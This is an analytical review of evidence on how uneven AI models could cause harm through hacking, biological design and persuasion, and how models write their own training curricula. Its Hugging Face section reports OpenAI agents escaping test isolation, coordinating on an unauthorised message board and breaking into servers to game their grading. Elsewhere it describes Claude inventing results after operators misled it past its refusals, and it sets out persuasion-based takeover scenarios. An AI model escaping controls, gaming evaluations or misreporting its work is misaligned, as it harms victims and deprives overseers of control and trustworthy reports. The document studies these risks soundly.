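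This result is evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what they have learned and would be helpless against unexpected network defences. It is not conclusive, because hacking, like coding, has plentiful data and results that are easy to check. A model might invent new attacks and still fail in a field without those advantages. GPT-6 Astra is also a less clear example than Opus 4.6 of a model with serious gaps, since newer models have done far better than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

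The range still differed from a real company in several ways that helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- One standard protection was off because it didn't work well with the simulation.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

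AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve the results, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The range was small and had no real users, so it is hard to compare with an ordinary company.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who wants to cause widespread damage can choose weaker targets.

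Zero Energy was difficult, but it had no security team to respond to attacks. That matters most for the view that catastrophe requires general reasoning, because that view depends on opponents adapting.

### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

Real attacks do face human defenders. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

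People chose the targets, decided when to move from gathering information to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords and made the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that this was 10% to 20% of the total effort. Claude did the rest, which included finding weaknesses, gaining access, moving through the networks and sorting stolen data by its value to the spies. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

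This is close to the planning-zombie argument, in which a person supplies the strategy that an AI lacks. But Claude could do more than one kind of task. It decided on its own how to carry out long stretches of the work and kept track of campaigns that lasted several days. It lacked an accurate understanding of why it was doing the work, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks and the operators had to mislead it.

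Claude also made mistakes that a competent human hacker would probably not make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to cyberattacks with no human involvement.

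The mistakes slowed the attackers, but people could catch the errors because many of Claude's claims were easy to check, such as whether a password worked. If Claude had invented the results of a long biology experiment, the error might have wasted months. In the espionage campaign, a few minutes of human attention at a time were enough to get useful work from an unreliable model. Anthropic doesn't say how long the checking took or how many of the failed intrusions were due to Claude's errors, so it's unclear how much this weakness hindered the attackers.

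The account is also limited because Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product and could see only what happened on its systems. The share of work done by the model is an estimate, and it doesn't measure how important each task was, since choosing a target, for example, takes a person little time but determines who is harmed.

Claude's greatest advantage may have been speed. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several every second, a rate no human team could match. The operators mostly used widely available security tools, and Anthropic describes their custom software as a way to connect these tools to the model. So the campaign is better evidence that an uneven model can do ordinary hacking on an unusual scale than that it can invent attacks beyond human ability.

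### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they escaped those restrictions.

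OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the research non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

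The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator-level control of part of the company's computing system and saw a limited amount of internal data. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests on July 20.

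The agents did all this because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them. Each had to retrieve a piece of data as proof that it had broken into a program by a particular route. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agents were supposed to use did not allow a successful attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's own models before the incident, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

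Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that gave them the right answers. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, in case the grading program also checked how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grading. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. OpenAI says the whole effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

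This was a serious misjudgment, but it is weak evidence of a reasoning gap. The agents had read the paper that introduced the test, and it described the check they expected. A person with the same information might have believed the same thing. The agents were wrong about a fact they had no simple way to discover, rather than unable to solve an easy problem.

The incident still bears on whether poor judgment makes an AI safer, a question Sotala left open. Better information would have removed the main reason for the attack, and the agents' mistake did not stop them from breaking in. An AI can be good at getting into other people's computers while being wrong about what it stands to gain, and that kind of error neither serves the AI's interests nor protects the victim.

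The agents were also bad at reaching the goal they had set themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that they never discovered a general way to fool the grading program during the period investigated. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and the investigators could not tell how much of their cooperation helped and how much was a distraction. These failures might have prevented any damage if causing it had required a long and accurate plan, but the break-in still harmed the victim, even though it was useless to the agents.

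The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and they agreed with OpenAI to leave out some questions, such as how well its safeguards had worked. The exact numbers may therefore be off, but OpenAI also reported that the agents under investigation broke into Hugging Face and misunderstood the grading.

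A model that fails a demanding test may still be able to harm an organisation that is easier to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range, yet it reproduced part of the attack on Hugging Face and copied some private test data from the site into a public dataset. It had help from other agents, and the real system had weaknesses that the simulated one lacked.

### Why general-purpose models did so well

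These cases are strong evidence that a general-purpose model can break into computer networks despite failing at things people find easy. Attacks often don't require the skills the model lacks, such as solving wordless puzzles. When an attack does require them, the model can try again or a person can check its work. Several models working together can also share what they find.

The harm so far has been far below a catastrophe in Sotala's sense. The attackers in the two real cases stole information, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported any deaths. Anthropic ended one campaign by banning the spies' accounts, and Hugging Face ended the other by cutting off the agents' access, so the cases don't show that a model could keep control of important systems while determined people tried to remove it. More recent attacks may have been more disruptive. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack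 of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left some of its online services down for days. But Engadget doesn't say how much of the attack AI carried out, so this case can't show whether a model's weaknesses made any difference.

A specialised system would have lacked many of the abilities that made these attacks possible. The models had to read about unfamiliar software, write programs, interpret unexpected results and decide what to try next. Claude could also judge which stolen documents would interest a spy. If a program could only find flaws in code, people would have to carry out the rest of the attack, which would take more than a few minutes of supervision. The program might still be very useful to a skilled team, but AISI tested general-purpose models, and those tests don't measure how useful a specialised one would be.

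Malicious software can do great harm without general reasoning, as the WannaCry worm did. A specialised AI might help people build a worse worm by finding a flaw nobody else knew about. The harm would then depend on how many computers had the flaw and how quickly their owners could fix it. A model's ability to direct a long attack, which these evaluations mostly test, would matter much less.

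## Biology and persuasion: what a single strong skill adds

Most of a cyberattack happens on computers, so a model that is good at hacking can do most of the work itself. In biology and persuasion, people still have to carry out some of the steps. Someone has to grow cells and handle samples after a model designs a genome, and a listener has to act on a model's argument, often against other people's wishes. How much harm a strong skill adds therefore depends on whether anyone can do the remaining steps.

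As an invented example, suppose a biology project needs both a working design and successful laboratory work, and the chance of a working design without AI is 10%. A novice with a 5% chance of success in the laboratory would complete the project 0.5% of the time, and a skilled team with an 80% chance would complete it 8% of the time. An AI model that always produced a working design would raise these figures to 5% and 80%. Both would be ten times as likely to succeed, but the novice would still fail 95% of the time.

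### What genome design models can do

Two kinds of AI could help with a biological project. A biological design model is a specialised system that generates DNA or protein sequences, and it mainly affects what a skilled team can make. A chat assistant is a general-purpose model with uneven abilities. It can explain a procedure and suggest why it went wrong, so it mainly affects how many people can do the work.

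Some design models learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) used one called Evo as a kind of autocomplete in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. They gave it the DNA that normally surrounds genes with a certain function, and it generated new sequences likely to have related functions. They then tested some of these sequences in the laboratory.

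A whole genome is much harder to design than a gene, because its parts have to work together and a single mutation can stop it from working. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete genomes designed with these models. The researchers started from a well-studied natural bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, with 11 genes. Evo and its successor, Evo 2, generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers made nearly 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses.

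Some of the 16 designed phages did things their natural relatives could not. A mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the original virus, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed. One designed genome was only about 93% similar to its closest known natural match, and some classification guidelines treat anything below 95% as a new species. King and colleagues add that earlier attempts to engineer phages with longer genomes or faster killing had struggled, partly because people don't understand the biology well enough. The models therefore seem better than people at this one task, although the experiment didn't compare them with human designers.

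People still did much of the work. They chose the original virus and the bacterium it should infect, decided what traits a good genome should have, and wrote software to pick the most promising candidates. They then had the DNA made and tested it in live bacteria. Brian Hie, who leads the group, says in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that the model wrote each genome in a single pass and that the team added nothing. But the success rate of one in 19 applies only to the candidates the team selected, so it partly reflects their judgement.

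A high failure rate matters little in this research because researchers can quickly and safely test whether a design kills the bacteria. Nobody has a similar test for whether a new virus would spread among people. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a plausible sequence may not be a workable genome. As designs move further from anything in nature, comparisons with known relatives become less informative and laboratory tests matter more. A design model that is usually wrong can therefore be very useful for making antibacterial treatments but much less useful for making a weapon.

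As a safeguard, Evo 2's developers also left certain viruses out of its training data, including those that infect people. King and colleagues report that this prevented the original models from designing such viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2, and Hie acknowledges that malicious people could use modified versions. He thinks natural pathogens are a greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce. He also expects tools like Evo 2 to help people defend against natural and man-made outbreaks.

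The resistance experiment gives some support to his point about defence. His comparison with natural pathogens is weaker evidence for releasing the models freely, because it only describes the danger now. It doesn't show that designed viruses will remain the smaller danger as the models improve, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### A trial with 153 novices

If laboratory work is the main obstacle, a chat assistant that taught it well could increase the danger more than a better design model would. Language models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

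The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks. Three of these formed a core sequence representing the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

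Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. AI users did somewhat better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, although it met it among people who attended nearly every session.

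So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to AI more than doubling its likelihood. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis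 would be.

The AI group also did better in a separate analysis of partial progress, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish, which fits what participants said about it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. The assistants gave good step-by-step instructions but often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences. People who used AI more did not do better, and the AI group came to see it as less useful over the eight weeks.

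Judging by the trial, the assistants of mid-2025 probably could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The trial provides less evidence about two other groups of users.

Experts may gain more from AI than the novices did. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and combine a model's suggestions with existing skills, which the novices often could not do. An expert also starts with a much better chance of success in the laboratory, so fixing one remaining weakness could make a much bigger difference to the final result. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI sped up trained researchers.

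The second is anyone using a newer model. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the second half of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. Later assistants may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and some can use specialised biological software, which gives a person help from both kinds of AI at once. People may also get better at using the assistants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

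In other ways, the trial was easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and the researchers simplified some tasks and let people do them separately. Completing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. An actual attack would also require a dangerous pathogen and a way to spread it. If AI made the laboratory part of an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the other steps no easier, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would also rise 1.4 times, but from a much lower starting point. The increase would be larger if AI helped with the other steps too, which the trial did not test.

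### Whether European law covers design models

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act's preamble mentions help with biological weapons as one such danger.

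A chat assistant clearly meets the definition, while a model that only designs phage genomes almost certainly doesn't, however good it is. Evo 2 is a harder case because it can do several tasks with DNA from every branch of life. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only writes DNA fails the second condition. The guidelines aren't binding, so a regulator could still decide otherwise.

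The EU AI Act's duties to assess systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. They therefore probably don't cover specialised biological models, even if a model's one skill is more dangerous than anything a chat assistant can do. The Act also exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. Laws on pathogens and laboratory safety still apply to anyone who tries to make what a model has designed.

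Aguirre's licensing policy would have the same gap without his exception for virology systems. Generality is a reasonable guide to how many ways people could misuse a model, but a poor guide to how bad the worst misuse could be. The Act's approach makes more sense if the main danger is that assistants will help large numbers of unskilled people than if it is a small, skilled team with a very good design tool.

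### How persuasive the models are

Persuasion is one of Sotala's crucial capabilities. It requires no laboratory work, and a single model can hold thousands of conversations at once. The best evidence on how AI compares with humans at persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations.

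In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human persuader or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. For comparison, some people chatted about a neutral topic instead. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world debating champions. Most of the skilled groups had time to prepare, and the top four in each could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose which proposals everyone argued about.

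| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the debaters is based only on AI conversations in the same experiment, while the other leads combine several experiments. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

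In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose by one point, which could have been chance. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words at a time and took a minute and a half.

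The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say rather than special insight into people, so an AI doesn't need superhuman understanding to be superhuman at persuasion. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims was closely related to how much people changed their minds. Speed may also have been Claude's greatest advantage in the espionage campaign.

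The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, even though it did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

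These effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave. A single conversation can win a donation or perhaps a signature on the day, but months later only a small change in opinion remains. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

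### Kokotajlo on damage to collective reasoning

Long before these experiments, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Persuasion Tools* that AI could seriously damage the way societies reason without being generally intelligent or having goals. Weak versions of most such persuasion tools, he noted, already existed. Campaigns analysed data to refine their messages, and recommendation programs chose what people read. He expected chatbots to join them, along with "coaches" that would advise a person on how to persuade someone else.

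Kokotajlo was mainly worried that ideological groups could use persuasion tools to make their own members more committed as well as to recruit outsiders. Larger groups would have more money and data to improve their tools, so the world might end up with fewer but stronger ideologies. People would then find it harder to compromise or notice their mistakes. He thought this could contribute to wars and revolutions, and make it harder to deal with other problems, including dangerous AI.

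He called the argument speculation and expected gradual change, with defences improving too. He gave only a 5% probability that persuasion tools were a more important problem than controlling advanced AI. But he thought even small improvements could matter, for example if an ideology's messages spread 10% faster.

In the post's subtitle, Kokotajlo asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". A reader objected that people don't usually call the effects he described a takeover, and Kokotajlo agreed that the phrase had been a mistake. He then imagined people who set a persuasion tool to promote some strange goal, try it on themselves as a joke, and become so committed that they keep using it. They would do all the planning and fighting, but for a goal the tool had fixed in their minds. He still thought one could fairly call this an unusual kind of AI takeover, though he admitted the joke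 version was very unrealistic. The realistic version is people using such tools to become more faithful to beliefs they already hold.

Here too, people supply the general reasoning that the AI lacks. This case differs from the planning zombie because the people who direct the tool may also be harmed by it, even if nobody intends harm.

One critic replied that little of this is specific to AI, since education and new media also change which ideas spread. The critic also doubted that persuasion tools could make people pursue a goal as odd as making paperclips, because people promoting more attractive ideas would have an advantage. Kokotajlo accepted the point about paperclips but saw no reason to expect attractive ideas to be good or true. Another reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo thought this might be a better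 description of the danger.

The later experiments support part of his case. General-purpose chatbots became more persuasive in text than skilled people while still having obvious weaknesses elsewhere. More worryingly, participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with changes of mind as true ones. If most arguments came from such systems, society would depend heavily on whoever controls their output.

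However, some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so people might be better informed if those models displaced misleading human campaigns. The effects also faded, which is evidence against a lasting change from occasional use. In Kokotajlo's scenario, people use the tools constantly, on themselves and on others who already share their views, and no experiment has tested that.

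### From conversations to power over institutions

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a country with only slightly more persuasive skill than people have. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained enormous power with only human abilities. An AI could help several ambitious people and give more support to those who made progress. The leaders of AI companies would be obvious early targets, because their companies' products reach so many people and write so much of the world's software.

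One objection is that dictators were mostly lucky. The essay replies that an AI could wait for a crisis and back many people at once. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the chances would not be independent, because the candidates would compete with one another, and the discovery that an AI was helping one could lead people to investigate the rest.

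The word "slightly" also makes the argument sound more modest than it is. It refers only to persuasion, but the AI is a superintelligence that can also plan for years, judge which candidates are promising and eventually do without people. A system that was only good at winning arguments would be in a much weaker position. One reader asked what an AI would do with its new power if it could not run a civilisation without humans. Another answered that it could convince everyone that AI was safe and get them to build the robots it needed. Doing so would require a long and accurate plan, and therefore general reasoning as well as persuasion.

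Another reader described a route that requires less ability from the AI. A likeable but not especially clever model attracts talented people, who trust each other because they all trust it, and these people do the difficult work. This is more plausible for an uneven general-purpose model. As evidence that it could happen, the essay cites people who have already harmed their own lives under the influence of chatbots. Such cases show that vulnerable people can become deeply attached to a model, but not that the model can direct a disciplined organisation.

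Winning debates and donations is weak evidence of power over institutions. The participants had little at stake, and most had no one trying to talk them out of what they had just heard. A minister considering a major decision has to deal with advisers, rivals and a legal process, and could lose office by getting it wrong. The experiments also measured average shifts across many people, so they don't show how likely an AI is to get a particular person to do a particular thing, which is what Sotala's example of manipulating a head of state requires.

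Reaching people is also difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effect they measured requires people to spend many minutes in a text conversation with the AI, and that their participants were paid to do so. Mass campaigns usually differ much more in how many people see a message than in how persuasive the message is. An AI's ability to hold a huge number of cheap conversations may therefore matter more than its lead over human debaters in each one. Platforms and governments can limit that ability, for example by checking that accounts belong to real people.

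The AIs in the experiments were also talking to strangers. Friends and trusted advisers may be harder to out-persuade, and people may be more persuasive in person than in writing. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and many may come to trust an assistant more than a stranger. An official who consults one every day would give it far more chances to persuade them than a single 14-minute conversation.

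A persuasive AI could still do serious damage with help from people who already have power. A political party or government that controls the best system could use it shortly before a close election, when a small and temporary shift in opinion might decide the result. Its opponents would probably have persuasive AI too, unless the companies that build the systems refused to serve them or designed the systems to favour one side. If the companies did either, the advantage would come from control over access as well as from persuasive skill.

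## How a model builds its own training curriculum

Forethought expects AI to write training tasks for its successors, while Reed doubts that such tasks would be realistic enough to teach most skills. Researchers have already built small systems that write training tasks. Most of these systems train on mathematics or programming, and most use fairly small language models. They all have to find tasks of the right difficulty and determine which answers are correct.

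### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

A common form of reinforcement learning, group-relative training, compares a model's scores on several attempts at the same task. According to the formula that Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *SwS*, attempt *i*, with score *r*, has an "advantage" of:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training program makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If four of eight attempts are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

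If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Chance of a mix in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The model also learns more when its attempts split evenly between success and failure. The average absolute value of the advantages is 1 when half of the attempts succeed, but 0.66 when one in eight does.

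This makes it hard for a model to close a reasoning gap by practising directly on the problems it fails. At a success rate of 1%, a model needs 69 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success. If the success rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. A curriculum can provide easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, in the hope that learning these will enable it to solve the harder ones.

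### Self-play

AlphaZero gets tasks of the right difficulty by playing against itself. It starts with the rules of a game and an untrained network. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. It then trains the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. The improved network plays both sides in the next games, so the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

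Mathematics has no opponent and no winner. A model that practises on a fixed set of problems will eventually master some and keep failing others, and it will learn little from either kind. Researchers have therefore trained models to write new problems, a role roughly like the opponent's in self-play.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

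- **Deduction:** It predicts the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** It finds an input that would make the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** It writes a program from a short description and some example inputs and outputs. The program must also work on hidden examples.

For the first two kinds, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
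2. The programming language Python runs the program to find the output. The system discards programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The training program rewards the model for writing useful puzzles and for solving them.

For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs for it, along with the description.

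A correct solution earns 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. The reward for writing a valid puzzle depends on *s*, the share of attempts that solve it:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise 1 − s

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. Their training method differs slightly from the group-relative one because it compares each score with the average for all puzzles of the same kind. As a result, even a puzzle that the model always solves can affect its training.

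The main test used a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and extra training on code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. The mathematics score rose most, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the puzzles were about code.

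Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems. So the benefit seems to depend heavily on what the model knows at the start.

The Llama version also occasionally produced what Zhao and colleagues call "concerning chains of thought". The rewards depend only on the puzzles, the answers and their format, so they don't discourage such reasoning.

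### R-Zero

Running a program in Python shows what it does, but Python cannot directly check the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary language. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a vote instead. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn while the other stayed fixed.

The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a share *q* of the answers match it, the Challenger's reward is:

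1 − 2 × |q − ½|

The Challenger's reward for a question is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree and zero when they all do. The system reduces the reward if the Challenger writes many similar questions at once. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. As the Solver improves, its answers to the old questions agree more often, so the Challenger has to write harder ones to keep earning rewards.

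The reward measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose four of the ten answers are 12 and the other six are all different. Training will make the Solver answer 12 more often. If 12 is right, the Solver becomes more reliable at something it could already do some of the time, but if 12 is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered, but it can make a reasoning gap worse if the model usually makes the same mistake.

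In the paper's detailed results, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9 after three rounds. Questions from a Challenger with no special training raised the score to only 45.0, so about two-thirds of the gain came from teaching the Challenger to write better questions. The model's score on more general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2. The abstract gives different gains, 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. With further training the mathematics score fell, and the votes became less accurate as the questions got harder.

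Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero did better in mathematics than Absolute Zero with all four starting models they tried. Practising mathematics itself with an unreliable verifier may therefore be better than practising a related subject with a reliable one. They also tried using a single model as both Challenger and Solver, as Absolute Zero does, but that model improved only in the first round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero has less of this problem because it checks answers by running Python code.

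Two later systems add outside help to the same process. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the question-writer a few human examples and picks medium-difficulty tasks from a mix of human-written and machine-written ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the process to questions that require looking things up, often in several steps, and relies on a search engine for the facts.

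### Finding weaknesses and practising them

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward difficult problems but don't target particular weaknesses. A model trained this way could keep writing hard algebra problems and stay bad at geometry. SwS (self-aware weakness-driven problem synthesis) instead starts from the model's failures.

Liang and colleagues first trained a model on existing mathematics problems, going through the set several times and recording its accuracy on each problem every time. They count a problem as a weakness if it meets two conditions:

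- The model's accuracy never reaches 50%.
- Its accuracy tends to fall as training continues.

A problem with accuracies of 40%, 30% and 20% would qualify, but one with 10%, 20% and 40% would not, because ordinary training is already fixing it. Taken literally, the conditions also exclude problems that the model always gets wrong, since an accuracy that stays at zero isn't falling. The formula misses these clearest reasoning gaps, though the method is meant for problems that a model consistently fails.

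The system then builds new problems from the failures:

1. A language model identifies the concepts behind each failed problem. For one geometry problem, these included the properties of equilateral triangles and distances in three-dimensional space.
2. The system combines related concepts from the same topic, giving more new problems to topics with higher failure rates. If the only two topics were geometry and algebra, with failure rates of 30% and 10%, geometry would get three-quarters of the new problems.
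3. A language model writes a problem for each combination, and other models help to reject bad ones.
4. A reasoning model answers each new problem several times. The system keeps the problem if at least half of these answers agree.
5. The original model attempts the problems too. It then trains on the ones it solved about 25% to 75% of the time, mixed with the original set.

Models that also trained on the new problems scored higher than models that trained for just as long on the original problems alone. On average over eight mathematics tests, the gain was 10.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, 7.7 for one with 32 billion and 2.5 for one with 3 billion. In intermediate algebra, one of its weakest topics, the 7-billion-parameter model could solve about 20% more of the problems it had consistently failed.

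The averages partly reflect luck. Two of the eight tests come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each of the two has only 30 problems, and the headline figures use one attempt at each problem, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that test's score. Liang and colleagues also report averages over 32 attempts. Using those averages for the two AIME tests reduces the overall gains to about 8.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

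Other models did most of the teaching in these experiments. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the problems, and specialised reasoning models answered them. When a 14-billion-parameter model did every step on its own, the average gain was only 1.2 points. Liang and colleagues think its problems were too easy. The small gain suggests that the outside models contributed a lot, but it doesn't show exactly how much because that trial used a different starting model.

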